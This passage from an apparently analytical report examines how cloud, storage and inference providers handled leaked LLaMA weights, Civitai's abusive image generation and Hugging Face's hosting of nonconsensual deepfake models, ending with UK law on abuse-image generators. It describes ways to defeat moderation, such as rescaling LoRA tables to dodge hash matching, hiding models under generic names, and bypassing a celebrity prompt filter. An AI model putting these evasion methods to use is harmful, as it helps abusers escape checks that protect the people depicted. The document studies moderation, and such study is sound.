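Two weeks later, on 20 March, OpSec Online sent GitHub a copyright notice on Meta's behalf (Meta, 2023). The notice listed only the address of Presser's *llama-dl* repository. OpSec asked GitHub to remove access to it and take action against the account holder. OpSec seems to have used a template for film or television piracy, since it accused GitHub of "hosting and/or facilitating the downloading and/or streaming" of Meta's property.

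Other users had made hundreds of forks, or copies of the repository under their own accounts. OpSec wrote that it had reviewed a "representative number" and believed that all or most of them infringed to the same extent. Because the network had more than 100 repositories, GitHub applied the notice to all 403, including Presser's. Any fork whose owner had deleted the script would also have been taken down.

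None of these repositories needed to contain any weights. Presser's held a page of explanation and a short script with the addresses of the files on R2. Anyone who had already copied the script could keep using it as long as the files stayed on R2.

There seems to be no public record of a notice from Meta to Cloudflare, or of what happened to the R2 copy. Meta may still have sent one. GitHub publishes the notices it acts on, which is why people know about the GitHub notice, but a letter to a storage company could easily stay private. Cloudflare could also have deleted the files on its own initiative, or Presser could have deleted them himself.

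In June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked Meta for documents about its efforts to track the leaked model, including takedown notices and cease-and-desist letters (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). A complete answer would show whether Cloudflare received any such notice or letter.

It is odd that Meta pursued the script if it left the files alone. OpSec may have searched for pages that mentioned LLaMA and found the widely shared GitHub page but not the storage behind it. Meta may also have cared more about discouraging casual users than about the files. If Meta did write to Cloudflare, the notice to GitHub was a sensible second step, because it stopped people from finding any replacement copy through the same page.

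GitHub restored the material after the affected user filed a counter-notice arguing that it did not qualify for copyright, and Meta appears to have taken no further legal action, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, which summarises Business Insider's reporting. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* warns that anyone who files a counter-notice consents to being sued. The page was online again in November 2025, with shawwn's account of the R2 copy still on it.

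### Whether anyone owns the weights

Meta's notice relied on the assumptions that a script can infringe copyright by leading people to files and that copyright protects those files.

Meta's complaint about Presser's script was reasonable if the LLaMA weights were protected by copyright. Meta could hardly have claimed to own the script itself, since GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* says that web addresses and data are generally not copyrightable. But the DMCA also covers links that lead to infringing material, and Presser had written the script solely to fetch LLaMA.

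The second assumption is much weaker. American copyright protects only works with a human author, and nobody writes a model's weights. Developers choose the training data and network design, and then an automatic process adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts the data well. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) consider the human contribution to the weights at least as abstract as writing a prompt for an image generator, and conclude that weights may well fall outside copyright. The weights are also functional, and copyright doesn't cover methods or systems.

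Compiled software is the best counterexample to the claim that weights can't be copyrighted because people can't read them. Object code is an unreadable string of ones and zeros, yet copying it infringes copyright. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a mechanical translation of something a programmer wrote by hand, while weights have no such original. This distinction seems right, although a court might give more credit to the engineers' choices. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) noted this August that no court has settled the matter.

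European law offers another possible basis for owning the weights. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) argues that they could count as a database, because they are a collection of numbers that a computer can retrieve individually. European law gives database makers a separate right that protects their investment and doesn't require an author. But this right is not copyright, so it could not support a DMCA notice to an American company such as GitHub or Cloudflare.

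Writers and publishers might have a claim on the weights too. The same paper treats the weights as a compressed copy of the works in the training data, or as something derived from them. If courts accepted this, an author whose book was in the training data could send a notice to any company that stored the model. In November 2023 the judge in a case that authors had brought against Meta called one version of the idea "nonsensical", because he saw no way to regard the LLaMA models as an adaptation of the plaintiffs' books (quoted in Willison, 2023). Presser was also connected to this dispute because he had created Books3, one of the collections of books on which Meta trained LLaMA.

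Meta had other legal options, but they were hard to use against Cloudflare. Meta could have pursued the researcher who leaked the weights for breaking the terms of access, and Presser thought Meta could identify that person from the download link. Presser also conceded that knowingly using someone else's private link might be illegal. Neither argument applies to a person who later downloaded the files from R2, or to Cloudflare, which had not agreed to any terms with Meta about LLaMA.

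This uncertainty also matters for open-weight models, because their developers often attach conditions to them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examines 500 models and finds that 17.8% have custom licences restricting how people may use them. These are essentially copyright licences. If copyright doesn't cover the weights, a developer who objects to what a distributor has done with its model has a weaker basis for asking a host to delete it.

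A host rarely has to answer these legal questions, because following the DMCA's notice procedure protects it whoever is right. The outcome then depends mainly on who is willing to go to court, and many distributors are not. In May 2026 the Heretic project withdrew all its models derived from Llama after receiving a legal notice on Meta's behalf, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*.

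### What deleting the R2 copy could have achieved

Presser timed the three ways of getting the full set of weights, but he didn't run a controlled comparison. His estimates for the torrent range from six hours to more than 16, possibly because a torrent's speed changes with the number of people sharing it.

| Source | Average speed | Time for all four models | Who paid for delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
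| Meta's own link | About 200 MB/s | 19 minutes | Meta |
| R2 copy | 40 MB/s | 98 minutes | Cloudflare |
| Torrent | About 11 MB/s | About 6 hours | The people sharing it |

By these figures, deleting the R2 copy would have added about four and a half hours to a download, which is hardly an obstacle for someone who can leave a computer running overnight. Deletion would have put off some casual users, who could start Presser's script with a single command but would have needed special software for the torrent. It would also have broken tools like Dalai until their developers found another source.

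Deleting the R2 copy might have had more effect over time, since a torrent slows down or dies when people stop sharing it, while a copy on R2 stays just as fast as long as someone pays for storage. But Presser wrote on the first night that "the torrent isn't going anywhere", and for a model this popular he was probably right. Meta had already closed one central source, and Presser had replaced it in 75 minutes.

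The notice also came late, since the R2 copy had been public for 15 days by 20 March. Volunteers were already working on llama.cpp, a program that runs LLaMA on ordinary computers. It had 19,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub by 5 April, according to justine (2023), one of the contributors. Some of those users had obtained the weights from Meta legitimately, so the number doesn't measure the leak, but it shows how many people had a reason to want the files. If Meta had written to Cloudflare on the first morning and Cloudflare had acted within hours, fewer people would have got the model so easily, though the torrent would already have been two days old.

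Neither Meta's notice nor the counter-notice concerned whether LLaMA was dangerous. Hawley and Blumenthal raised that question, warning of fraud, malware and harassment, but only with Meta, which had released the model, and not with the companies that stored or linked to it. In 2010, by contrast, Senator Lieberman called on every company hosting WikiLeaks to drop it. Hawley and Blumenthal had little evidence of serious harm by June. Their examples were a program that wrote messages on the dating app Tinder and a Stanford chatbot, built on LLaMA, that its makers took down after it gave false and troubling answers. Presser thought the benefits would far outweigh the harms, though he also wrote that models like this might become dangerous within the following ten years.

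A provider that removed LLaMA as a harmful model would therefore have been acting on a forecast of harm, as Amazon did with the unpublished cables. Cloudflare's terms allowed this, but the company would have had trouble explaining why the R2 copy was too dangerous to store when Meta was giving the same weights to researchers and continuing its open releases.

### Llama 2 on Cloudflare

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 and let anyone download the weights under a licence that allowed most commercial use. On 26 September Cloudflare (2023) announced a partnership with Meta to offer the model on Workers, its developer platform, which had more than a million users. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, praised Meta for helping to make sure that "powerful AI is accessible to all developers".

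Cloudflare was more closely involved this time than it had been with Presser's copy. In March it had stored files for a customer, perhaps without knowing what they were. Now it was running a Llama model on its own machines and advertising it. Meta had trained the chat versions of Llama 2 to refuse some requests, which the original LLaMA was not trained to do, but it also released Llama 2 without that training. The more important change was that Cloudflare now had Meta's permission.

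In the announcement, Cloudflare wrote that until recently developers could use a large language model only through "calls to proprietary models". But smaller open models had been available for years, and that March a customer had been giving away LLaMA from Cloudflare's storage.

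## Civitai's loss of its computing provider, 2023

In December 2023 Civitai, a hub for image-generation models, lost OctoML, the start-up that ran models on its site. OctoML first filtered the images, then dropped Civitai four days after journalists published some of OctoML's internal messages. OctoML's role was similar to the one Cloudflare had just taken on with Llama 2. It ran other people's models on request and did not distribute the files. Its withdrawal is therefore a good test of what a provider achieves by refusing to run a model while the weights stay available.

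### What OctoML did for Civitai

Justin Maier, a developer in Boise, Idaho, started Civitai as a hobby project for users of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator. The technology journalist Goldman reports in *I interviewed the founder of Civitai* that the site grew in about a year from four people and fewer than 100,000 users to a staff of 15 and ten million visitors a month, with $5 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to Maier, most users came for LoRAs of particular characters or styles.

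Visitors to Civitai could download a model and run it on their own computer. From September 2023 they could also generate images on the site by typing a prompt, which suited people without a good graphics card. OctoML ran this service and generated the images on servers it rented from AWS, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. By December users were making three million images a day, by Civitai's count.

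Civitai kept its downloadable files with a different provider. The description published with its website's code lists Cloudflare as the storage provider. A copy from around February 2023 has the same line, so the arrangement began before the trouble with OctoML. The description doesn't specify which Cloudflare product the site uses or for which files. R2 is a likely candidate because it accepts the S3-style keys that the setup instructions require. If so, Cloudflare both stored the lasting copies of the models and delivered them.

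According to a later version of the description, image generation and training are among the functions that don't work when a developer runs the site on a home machine, because they depend on outside services. Losing one of those services shouldn't stop anyone from downloading a file, and 404 Media reported problems only with image generation. Some downloads may still have failed that week, but it is very unlikely that OctoML's exit was the cause.

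### Four days in December

404 Media published the messages, which came from OctoML's workplace chat on Slack, in an investigation on 5 December. In one, an OctoML co-founder was alarmed by Civitai's third most downloaded model. It was labelled "pretty SFW" (safe for work), yet the co-founder's short and fairly innocent prompt had produced something that "could be categorized as child pornography", according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Dropped by Computing Provider Over Nonconsensual Nude Pictures*. The reporters also saw prompts from users deliberately trying to make such images, or sexual images of real people without their consent.

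OctoML's staff had argued about the contract repeatedly before the story came out, and many had misgivings about the ethics and the legal risk. The risk was greater for OctoML than for a storage company because it was generating the images itself. The company decided to keep Civitai as a customer but stop promoting the relationship. A case study on its website described Civitai without naming it.

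Maier called much of the coverage misleading. He told Goldman that the figure of 60% sexual or otherwise unsafe content came from 50,000 images made in June, when the generator was still in internal testing, and that less than 20% of what people now posted would rate "PG-13" or above. He may well have been right about the sample, but the overall share of adult content has little bearing on the co-founder's worry, which was about what a very popular model produced from an ordinary prompt.

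Civitai introduced two measures on the day of the story. One blocked prompts that combined a celebrity's name with sexual words. When the reporters tested it on the Thursday, it stopped requests for nude pictures of Taylor Swift and Miley Cyrus but still allowed sexual images of other celebrities.

The other measure was an embedding, a small file that pushes an image model towards or away from something. Civitai applied it automatically whenever it detected a mature theme or keyword in a prompt, so that the model would avoid drawing children. An archived copy of the embedding's page shows that by that evening Civitai had applied it to more than 1.4 million images, nearly half of a day's production at Maier's rate of three million a day. Either the detector was very broad or people were making much more sexual material than they posted, in which case Maier's 20% understates how much of it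 OctoML was being asked to generate.

The embedding was also poorly suited to the co-founder's example, because it switched on when the prompt contained something sexual, and the prompt that had alarmed OctoML looked harmless. Checking the finished picture would be a better safeguard in such cases, and OctoML was well placed to do it.

OctoML at first indicated that it would keep working with Civitai, according to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*. Later that week it began filtering every image it generated for the site. A Civitai community manager warned users that the filter was "very conservative" and would probably block safe pictures. A simple request for a nude woman now produced the notice "Blocked by OctoML", so the filter also excluded lawful images of fictional adults, though nobody at OctoML seems to have considered such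 images the main problem.

Next to the notice, Civitai asked users whether the block was a mistake and linked to OctoML's contact form. On a second page, Civitai said it was looking for "another provider who believes in the open source way" and linked to the same form. Some users were angry, and one complained that without sexual content Civitai was like any other site. It is unusual for a company to direct a large user base to a supplier's contact form, and doing so can't have made OctoML more willing to keep working with Civitai.

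On Saturday 9 December, OctoML told 404 Media that it had decided to end its relationship with Civitai, citing its "commitment to ensuring the safe and responsible use of AI". It didn't explain why the filter was no longer enough. Civitai had already said publicly that it wanted to move the blocked work to another provider, so OctoML may have been dropping a customer that was already preparing to leave.

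### Who replaced OctoML

Civitai updated its page that same Saturday morning to announce a "new potential inference partner" and said that adult images might return the next day. It didn't name the partner, and it is unclear whether generation was fully back on Sunday. In the spring of 2024, 404 Media's *Idle GPUs Are the Devil's Workshop* said the break had "temporarily hampered" image generation and sent Civitai "scrambling for new providers". The generator never seems to have gone down completely while OctoML's filter was in place. An early version of the December story said that it wasn't working, but the reporters corrected this to say that only the model they had tried was failing.

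One of the later providers was Salad, which pays people for the use of their idle gaming PCs. Owners can spend the earnings on gift cards for games such as Fortnite and Roblox. PC Gamer's *An AI company has been generating porn with gamers' idle GPU time* quotes a Civitai spokesperson as saying that Salad handled "a portion of image generation depending on the time of day". The spokesperson told 404 Media that Civitai also used several other providers and was still adding more.

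Salad may have been the partner of 9 December. In a LinkedIn exchange in October, two months before the break, Maier and Salad's chief executive, Bob Miles, had discussed running a Stable Diffusion model on Salad's network, so Civitai had at least one possible alternative. By March 2024 Salad was supplying its customers with about a million hours of graphics-card time a month, and Maier wrote that he was happy to be "a big part of this".

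In an undated testimonial on Salad's website, Maier says that Civitai was using more than 600 consumer graphics cards there to make ten million images a day, or about one image per card every five seconds. That was over three times its output when OctoML left. The small number of cards helps to explain why Civitai could replace a specialised AI company with gamers' PCs. A hub that ran a language model the size of Llama 3 70B would find it harder to replace a provider, because the model's weights would not fit on any one of those cards.

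Civitai also divided up its computing work. Another company, RunPod, trained LoRAs for Civitai's users (868,069 LoRAs in one month), while image generation for visitors ran on separate infrastructure. After this, losing one supplier would probably have been much less disruptive than losing OctoML was.

The change of provider weakened oversight of what was being generated. OctoML's staff could see the images, and some of them objected. Salad sends jobs to strangers' computers in isolated containers, which keep the work separate from the rest of the machine, and wipes the results when each job ends, so the owners can't see the images. Salad may not be able to see them either, which 404 Media suggests as a possible reason why it classed every image-generation job as adult content. Owners could refuse adult jobs, and moderators on Salad's chat server said that the setting that allowed them was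 off by default. But the reporter who signed up found it on, and so did PC Gamer.

OctoML's departure may have left Civitai as the only company in the chain able to check the images, and its checks were poor. The reporters could easily get around the celebrity filter until 8 April 2024, four months after Civitai introduced it. Their workaround stopped working after they asked Civitai about it.

OctoML's filter was far stricter than anything Civitai had, so OctoML might have done more good by staying and keeping it. I think it probably couldn't have done so for long, because Civitai was looking for a new provider specifically to escape the filter.

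### Stopping the pictures and stopping the files

OctoML's actions did not affect the models on Civitai's download pages. Cloudflare, the likely storage provider, could have disrupted the downloads themselves.

| | OctoML stops generating images | Cloudflare stops storing the files |
|---|---|---|
| People who make images on the site | Lose the service until another provider takes over | May keep popular models for a while, if the generator has its own copies |
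| People who already have a model | Notice nothing | Notice nothing |
| People who want to download one | Notice nothing | Have to wait until Civitai restores the files elsewhere |
| What the provider can examine | Each prompt and each finished image | The weights, file names and the public page |
| A milder step it could take | Block single images | Delete single files |

Downloads mattered a great deal for sexual images of real people. Civitai offered models of particular people, including private individuals, and models of particular sex acts, but it didn't let users combine them on its site. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* describes how people downloaded one model of each kind, combined them on their own or a rented machine, and posted the results to porn sites, Telegram and social media. Someone whose likeness was in one of those models gained very little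 from OctoML's withdrawal.

The withdrawal did more to limit casual use. A visitor to Civitai's generator needed only a browser, while someone working from the model files needed suitable hardware or a cloud account, and some idea of how to use it. Hugging Face's chief executive had the same difference in mind in 2022, when he offered to keep GPT-4chan available for download with the playground switched off. How much casual use OctoML prevented depends on how long the service was impaired, and Civitai expected the disruption to last days.

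A company that runs a model can also justify its decision more easily. OctoML could look at pictures that its own rented machines had already produced, while anyone who wanted Cloudflare to delete LLaMA in March 2023 had to predict what people would do with it. One model may produce a thousand harmless images and one abusive one. OctoML could, at least in principle, block only the abusive image, whereas a storage company has to keep or delete the whole file.

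Maier defended adult content by citing the biblical parable in which servants must leave the weeds until the harvest, because pulling them up would uproot the wheat as well. He also made the argument in technical terms, telling Goldman that what a model learns about different parts of the body overlaps, so a model that handles genitals badly may also draw odd-looking fingers. If he is right, removing sexual models from the hub could make other models worse, since hobbyists build new ones by merging old ones. But a filter on finished images leaves the weights unchanged, so his argument gives hardly any reason to object to OctoML's first step, though it is a reason for caution about deleting files.

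The models of real people stayed on Civitai until 2025, when it banned them under pressure from payment companies rather than from any host. Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that the site's card processor had cut it off that May. Users later uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

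### Whether closeness or publicity decided the case

The user who typed the prompt, Civitai, OctoML and AWS each had a part in producing each image. The case gives some support to the view that the company closest to the content should act first. OctoML knew what the images looked like and could drop a single customer. AWS rented machines to OctoML, and could have stopped the images only by pressing OctoML to act or by suspending some or all of OctoML's service, which other customers relied on. There is no public sign that AWS did anything. After OctoML left, AWS had nothing more to decide unless Civitai's new partner also rented servers from AWS.

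Publicity could explain the timing of OctoML's departure without any private warning from AWS. OctoML had known about the images before 5 December and had chosen to carry on quietly, but that week they became public knowledge. Civitai, which was closer to its users than OctoML was, introduced its new rules on the day of the story, and it fixed the hole in its celebrity filter in April only after a reporter asked about it. AWS may also have spoken to OctoML in private, and a warning from the company that supplied its servers would have been a powerful reason to leave.

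Cloudflare had done much the same with 8chan and Kiwi Farms, keeping each site at first and dropping it after more public pressure. But Prince could at least point to new threats on Kiwi Farms between his two decisions, while OctoML gave no sign that it had learned anything new about Civitai between Tuesday and Saturday.

A defender of the closeness rule could fairly reply that the rule is about who is best able to judge, and that OctoML's co-founder judged the images correctly. The publicity also depended on closeness, since reporters had messages to publish only because people at OctoML had looked at the images and written down their worries. At a provider like Salad, there might have been no such messages to leak.

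The rule still doesn't address a company that sees the problem but prefers to keep the customer. AWS's current customer agreement does, because it requires the company to suspend an offending user immediately. If the same term applied in 2023, OctoML was arguably obliged to act as soon as its co-founder recognised what the model was producing. AWS would have had no easy way to find out, because the evidence was in OctoML's private chat.

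## Hugging Face: what a provider can see and remove in a hub's storage

OctoML's staff recognised the problem at Civitai because their machines produced the finished pictures. Amazon stores the files of Hugging Face, a much larger hub, but sees no such output. Hugging Face splits each model into small pieces and sends them to Amazon, while the hub keeps track of names, descriptions and user accounts. Amazon can still learn what a public model is for, but mostly by visiting the hub's web pages like anyone else.

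### How the hub cuts up a model

Hugging Face's documents indicate that it keeps the lasting copies on Amazon S3 and delivers them through Amazon's CloudFront, with cached copies of some data in Google Cloud. It may use other companies too. CloudFront's cached copies speed up small downloads, but they made no real difference for files of 50 GB or more in the speed test *Xet-backed Buckets vs plain S3*. The test machine downloaded those files at about a gigabyte a second, which few home connections can manage, so most people would hardly notice if the cache disappeared.

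The hub's storage system, Xet, divides each file into chunks of about 64 kilobytes. According to Hugging Face's *Xet Chunk-Level Deduplication Specification*, a program moves through the file, calculating a number from the bytes it has just read, and ends the chunk when that number fits a set pattern. The position of each cut therefore depends on the data around it. *An introduction to XET, Hugging Face's storage system (part 1)* (2026) gives the example of inserting "42" after the H in the alphabet, which changes only the chunk around the H. If the program cut at fixed distances, every later chunk would shift by two characters and count as new.

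The uploader's program then calculates a hash for each chunk, a short code that changes completely if the data changes at all. It packs the chunks into blocks of up to 64 MB, called xorbs. It uploads the xorbs first and then a list that refers to them, according to Hugging Face's *Upload Protocol*. To rebuild the file, a downloader's program takes the right range of chunks from each xorb and joins them in order. At these sizes, Llama 3 70B would be about two million chunks in 2,000 xorbs.

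Xet looks for matching chunks across all users and repositories and stores only those it doesn't already have, according to Hugging Face's *Deduplication*. This saves a lot of space when people upload many versions of the same files. In Hugging Face's *From Files to Chunks*, a collection of COVID-19 research papers with 50 updates took up 3.52 GB instead of 8.9 GB. If two people upload the same model, the second upload should add a page and a list of chunks but hardly any data.

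### What Amazon holds and what Hugging Face knows

Following one upload shows how the description of a model gets separated from its data:

1. The user signs in to Hugging Face, creates a page for the model and gives it a name and description. Hugging Face knows which account did this and can read the page.
2. The user's program cuts up the file and packs the xorbs. It puts only the file's own data in them, so they don't carry the model's title or the uploader's name.
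3. The xorbs go to S3. Amazon can see how large each one is, when it arrived and that it belongs to Hugging Face.
4. Hugging Face links the model's page to the list of chunks that make up the file.

Downloads work the same way in reverse. According to Hugging Face's *Xet is on the Hub*, the hub checks who is asking and directs the request to the right repository. Hugging Face is Amazon's customer throughout, whoever uploaded the model. The hub's previous system stored each file whole in S3, so Amazon could at least have opened one and seen that it was a model.

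Amazon's staff could still identify the xorbs that make up a public model by starting a download from its page and noting which ones the program fetches. They couldn't do this with a private repository. The lists of chunks may also be on Amazon's machines, but searching a customer's internal records is much more serious than reading a public web page, and a cloud company has strong commercial reasons to avoid it.

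Even if Amazon finds a model's xorbs, deleting them could break other models. Suppose a developer retrains the last few layers of a general model so that it stops refusing requests, then uploads the result. The unchanged layers match chunks that Xet already stores, so the new file mostly refers to the original model's xorbs. If Amazon deleted every xorb the altered model uses, it would also break the original and any other model that shares those layers. Hugging Face can instead take down the altered model's page and stop giving out its list, then delete the chunks once no other file uses them.

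With Xet, AWS can't easily use its right to remove particular content without Hugging Face's help. It would have to ask the hub to remove the model, and if the hub refused, its only options would be to delete blocks that other people's models might need or to suspend some or all of the account.

### What a weight file reveals

Cloudflare can learn more about a model when a small distributor stores whole files on its R2 service. Many open models come in a format called Safetensors. Most of a Safetensors file is binary, and Hugging Face gives it as an example of a file that people can't read by default, but it begins with a plain-text header that lists the name, dimensions and position of every table of numbers in the model. The names usually reveal whether the file is a language model, an image model or a LoRA, and often which family of models it belongs to.

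Some training programs also write notes into the header, such as the name of the base model and the captions of the training pictures. The captions can be incriminating, since they may name the person pictured. But an uploader can delete the notes without affecting how the model works.

The file's size is also informative because a LoRA is much smaller than a full model. For example, a layer's weights might form a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. Retraining the whole layer would produce a new table of the same size. A LoRA instead stores two narrow tables, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096, whose product is the change to the layer. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, 128 times fewer than the full table. This is how a LoRA of tens or hundreds of megabytes can modify an image model of several gigabytes.

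A LoRA does nothing without its base model, which is usually a general one with many lawful uses. The harmful part is often a small separate file, so a provider can remove it and leave the base model alone. The small size also helps distributors, who can put a 100 MB file on almost any free file-sharing service. A recipient who already has the base model needs nothing else.

Finally, a provider can get the file's hash, which is only useful if somebody has already identified the same file. None of this reveals what the model produces. To find that out, someone has to run it, and a LoRA has to be run with the right base model. Running a suspected abuse model can itself create illegal images, so a provider's staff can't simply test it.

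### Why hash matching misses altered models

Hash matching, the method behind Cloudflare's free image-checking tool, is the standard way to catch known child abuse images. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, is extending the practice to more sites, including pornography services, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's announcement *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*. Many hash-matching systems use perceptual hashes, which summarise how a picture looks, so a resized or slightly cropped copy still matches.

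The usual hash for a weight file is cryptographic and matches only an exact copy. Each of Xet's chunk hashes also matches only an exact copy, but of a small piece of the file, so comparing them can show that two files are partly the same.

| What someone does to the file | Hash of the whole file | Hashes of its chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Renames it or uploads it from another account | Same | Same |
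| Edits a note in the header | Different | Nearly all the same |
| Trains some layers further (fine-tuning) | Different | Different where the weights changed |
| Merges it with another model | Different | Different nearly everywhere |
| Stores each number with fewer bits (quantisation) | Different | Different nearly everywhere |

The second row of the table shows a small advantage for the hub. Changing one word in a file's header is enough to evade a list of whole-file hashes, but Hugging Face could still notice that the rest of the file matches a model it had removed. Hugging Face built Xet to save space and may not use it to detect re-uploads of removed models.

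Hobbyists routinely make the other two changes for ordinary reasons. A merge might average the numbers in two models, weighting one at 70% and the other at 30%, which changes almost every number. Quantisation rounds every number so that the model fits on a cheaper graphics card. After either change, the model can usually still do much of what the original could.

Deliberate evasion is even easier with a LoRA. Someone can double every number in one of its two tables and halve every number in the other. The product of the tables stays the same, so the LoRA produces the same pictures, but the new file shares almost no hashes with the old one. A provider with the complete file and a collection of known LoRAs could detect the copy by multiplying each LoRA's tables and comparing the products, but this wouldn't catch a LoRA retrained on the same photographs.

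An equivalent of perceptual hashing for models would have to summarise what a model does, which is much harder than summarising how a picture looks. Hash matching for weights is therefore good at finding only unaltered copies, but these were a large part of the problem in 2025.

### The 5,000 re-uploaded models

*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found more than 34,000 downloadable model variants for making images of identifiable people, the overwhelming majority of them on Civitai. When Civitai banned such models in May 2025, it gave uploaders a short grace period before removing the models. Users had already begun organising on the chat service Discord to save copies, and they uploaded many of these to Hugging Face. Some shared a program, also hosted on Hugging Face, that copied models from Civitai in batches.

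404 Media counted more than 5,000 of the re-uploaded models in July 2025. Its reporter started from a spreadsheet by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich, who had collected data from Civitai and found that it deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after the change. The spreadsheet listed each model's name, old link and SHA-256 hash. The reporter entered these details into the archivists' own website, which led to the copies on Hugging Face. The 5,000 were about a tenth of what Civitai had deleted, but there may have been more copies, since this method could find only those the archivists had listed.

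On Hugging Face the models had names like "LORA" or "Test model", so a search for a celebrity wouldn't find them. The descriptions were on the archivists' website, where a visitor could enter a model's old name, link or hash and get a page with its real name, sample images and one or more links to Hugging Face. This removes much of a hub's usual advantage over its storage company, because the hub's own page no longer explains what the file is for.

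It also made the archive website a weak point. Without the website, few people could have told one "Test model" from another. Meta had targeted a similar weak point in 2023, when it sent a notice about Presser's script although the files were stored elsewhere. A complaint to the archive website's host could have cut off access to thousands of models at once, at least until someone posted another copy of the index.

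Hugging Face didn't respond to 404 Media's requests for comment or say whether it would moderate the models. Its content policy banned sexual content "created without explicit consent", but had no explicit rule against models of real people. The reporter acknowledged that such a model produces sexual content only if someone asks for it. Two of the models were of Vladimir Putin, whom the reporter accepted people might reasonably want to mock, but the great majority were of female celebrities.

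Hugging Face had better grounds to act than this suggests. According to Gorwa and Veale, it promised in its 2023 policy to consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it. These models came from a site that had just banned them, and the uploaders were hiding what the models were. Hugging Face's pointer files record the SHA-256 hash of each large file, so it could have found the copies fairly easily by comparing these hashes with the ones in the researchers' spreadsheet, provided that the archivists hadn't altered the files. Amazon couldn't have used the spreadsheet to search its own storage, because a xorb contains different data from the whole file and so has a different hash.

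Hugging Face removed some models after further press coverage. Within about a week of 404 Media's story, the AI publication Transformer followed up with *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, which contrasted the hosted models with an article in which the company's executives had called deepfake pornography "massively harmful". A later piece, *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, reported that some or all of the content from the users Transformer had identified was gone, including a model for making sexual content with a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. Most of those users still seemed to have their accounts, and Transformer had found more such tools on the site.

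404 Media's article doesn't mention Amazon or any other infrastructure provider, but that is only weak evidence that none of them acted. If a hub removes content during AWS's two-day notice period, outsiders see only that the hub has removed it. AWS may also have written to Hugging Face without result. But AWS had an obvious reason not to press very hard, since Amazon had invested in Hugging Face in a 2023 funding round.

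If the hub had removed all 5,000 models, the archivists could have moved them elsewhere without much trouble. At 100 MB each, the collection would total 500 GB, which is less than four copies of Llama 3 70B and would fit on one ordinary disk. They presumably chose Hugging Face because it was free, fast and respectable.

### A model as content and as a tool

When Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan in 2022, one user objected that "a model is a tool". The company was still undecided that August, when its policy set rules for "human" content such as comments but only invited discussion of "technical" content such as models. It dropped the distinction in June 2023. Gorwa and Veale argue that a model can be both a tool and content, which makes it harder to moderate.

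A model counts as content if it has memorised material from its training data. The language model GPT-J, for example, memorised at least 1% of its training text. If a simple prompt can get an illegal text out of a model, Gorwa and Veale see little reason to treat the model differently from a compressed file that contains the text. They find it harder to classify a model that reconstructs something that wasn't in its training data in that form, such as a person's voice speaking new words. The hub may not discover this ability until many people are using the model.

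A model is a tool because people can use it for things its developer never planned. Gorwa and Veale suggest that a hub could judge a tool by its intended use, by misuse that has already happened or by what it could be used for. They compare these standards to legal rules based on intent, knowledge and strict liability, which holds a person responsible regardless of intent or knowledge.

Intended use is the easiest of these for a hub to judge, because developers usually describe it on the model's page. But an uploader can easily move that description elsewhere, as the 2025 re-uploads show. Misuse mostly happens on other people's computers, so the hub has to wait for someone to report it. To judge potential use, the hub has to test the model and decide how much risk is too much. On a strict reading, many general image models would fail.

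A storage company has the same difficulties and less evidence. It can read the public page, but it has no moderators who know the community, and it usually learns of misuse later than the hub does. Cutting off a distributor is easiest to justify when what the distributor has published makes the model's purpose obvious. If the complaint is that a general model might be dangerous, the provider would have to make a judgement that even the hub seldom has the resources to make.

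### Models that are illegal in themselves

For one type of model, Parliament has made that judgement instead. Section 72 of Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning a thing made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images or facilitating their creation. "Thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", which plainly covers a weight file. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. If a company commits the offence, any director who consented to it or connived at it is also guilty.

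The offence in section 72 wasn't in force in late August 2026, when the official text of the Act still marked it as prospective. The Act became law on 29 April, and the law firm DWF reported that certain parts took effect on 29 June. Under the Act's commencement rules, section 72 takes effect only on a date set by a minister. Unless a minister has brought it into force since August, prosecutors can't use it yet.

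The Protection of Children Act 1978 already applies to data "capable of conversion into" an indecent pseudo-photograph, and Gorwa and Veale thought that a generative model would sometimes fit that description. But they suggested several points at which a model might become legally equivalent to the images it can produce, such as when it comes with a suitable prompt. The new offence avoids this question because it depends on what someone made or adapted the model for. It covers a LoRA tuned on abuse images even if nobody has ever run it, but not a general image model that a determined user could misuse, unless someone has adapted it for that purpose.

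AWS and Cloudflare can both remove illegal content from their storage, and with this offence in force they wouldn't have to argue that a file of numbers counts as an abuse image. They would still need evidence of what the model was for. The offence doesn't require a storage company to search for such models. The company is exempt if it didn't know what the file was when the customer provided it, and promptly removes it or disables access once it knows. With Xet, doing so would mean getting Hugging Face to act or finding the right xorbs. If a hub refused to act, Amazon could face criminal liability over a single model.

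A CDN has a wider exemption, even for this material, under essentially the same conditions the DSA sets for caching. So Parliament has kept the distinction between storing and caching that the Anti-Defamation League wants Cloudflare to abandon.

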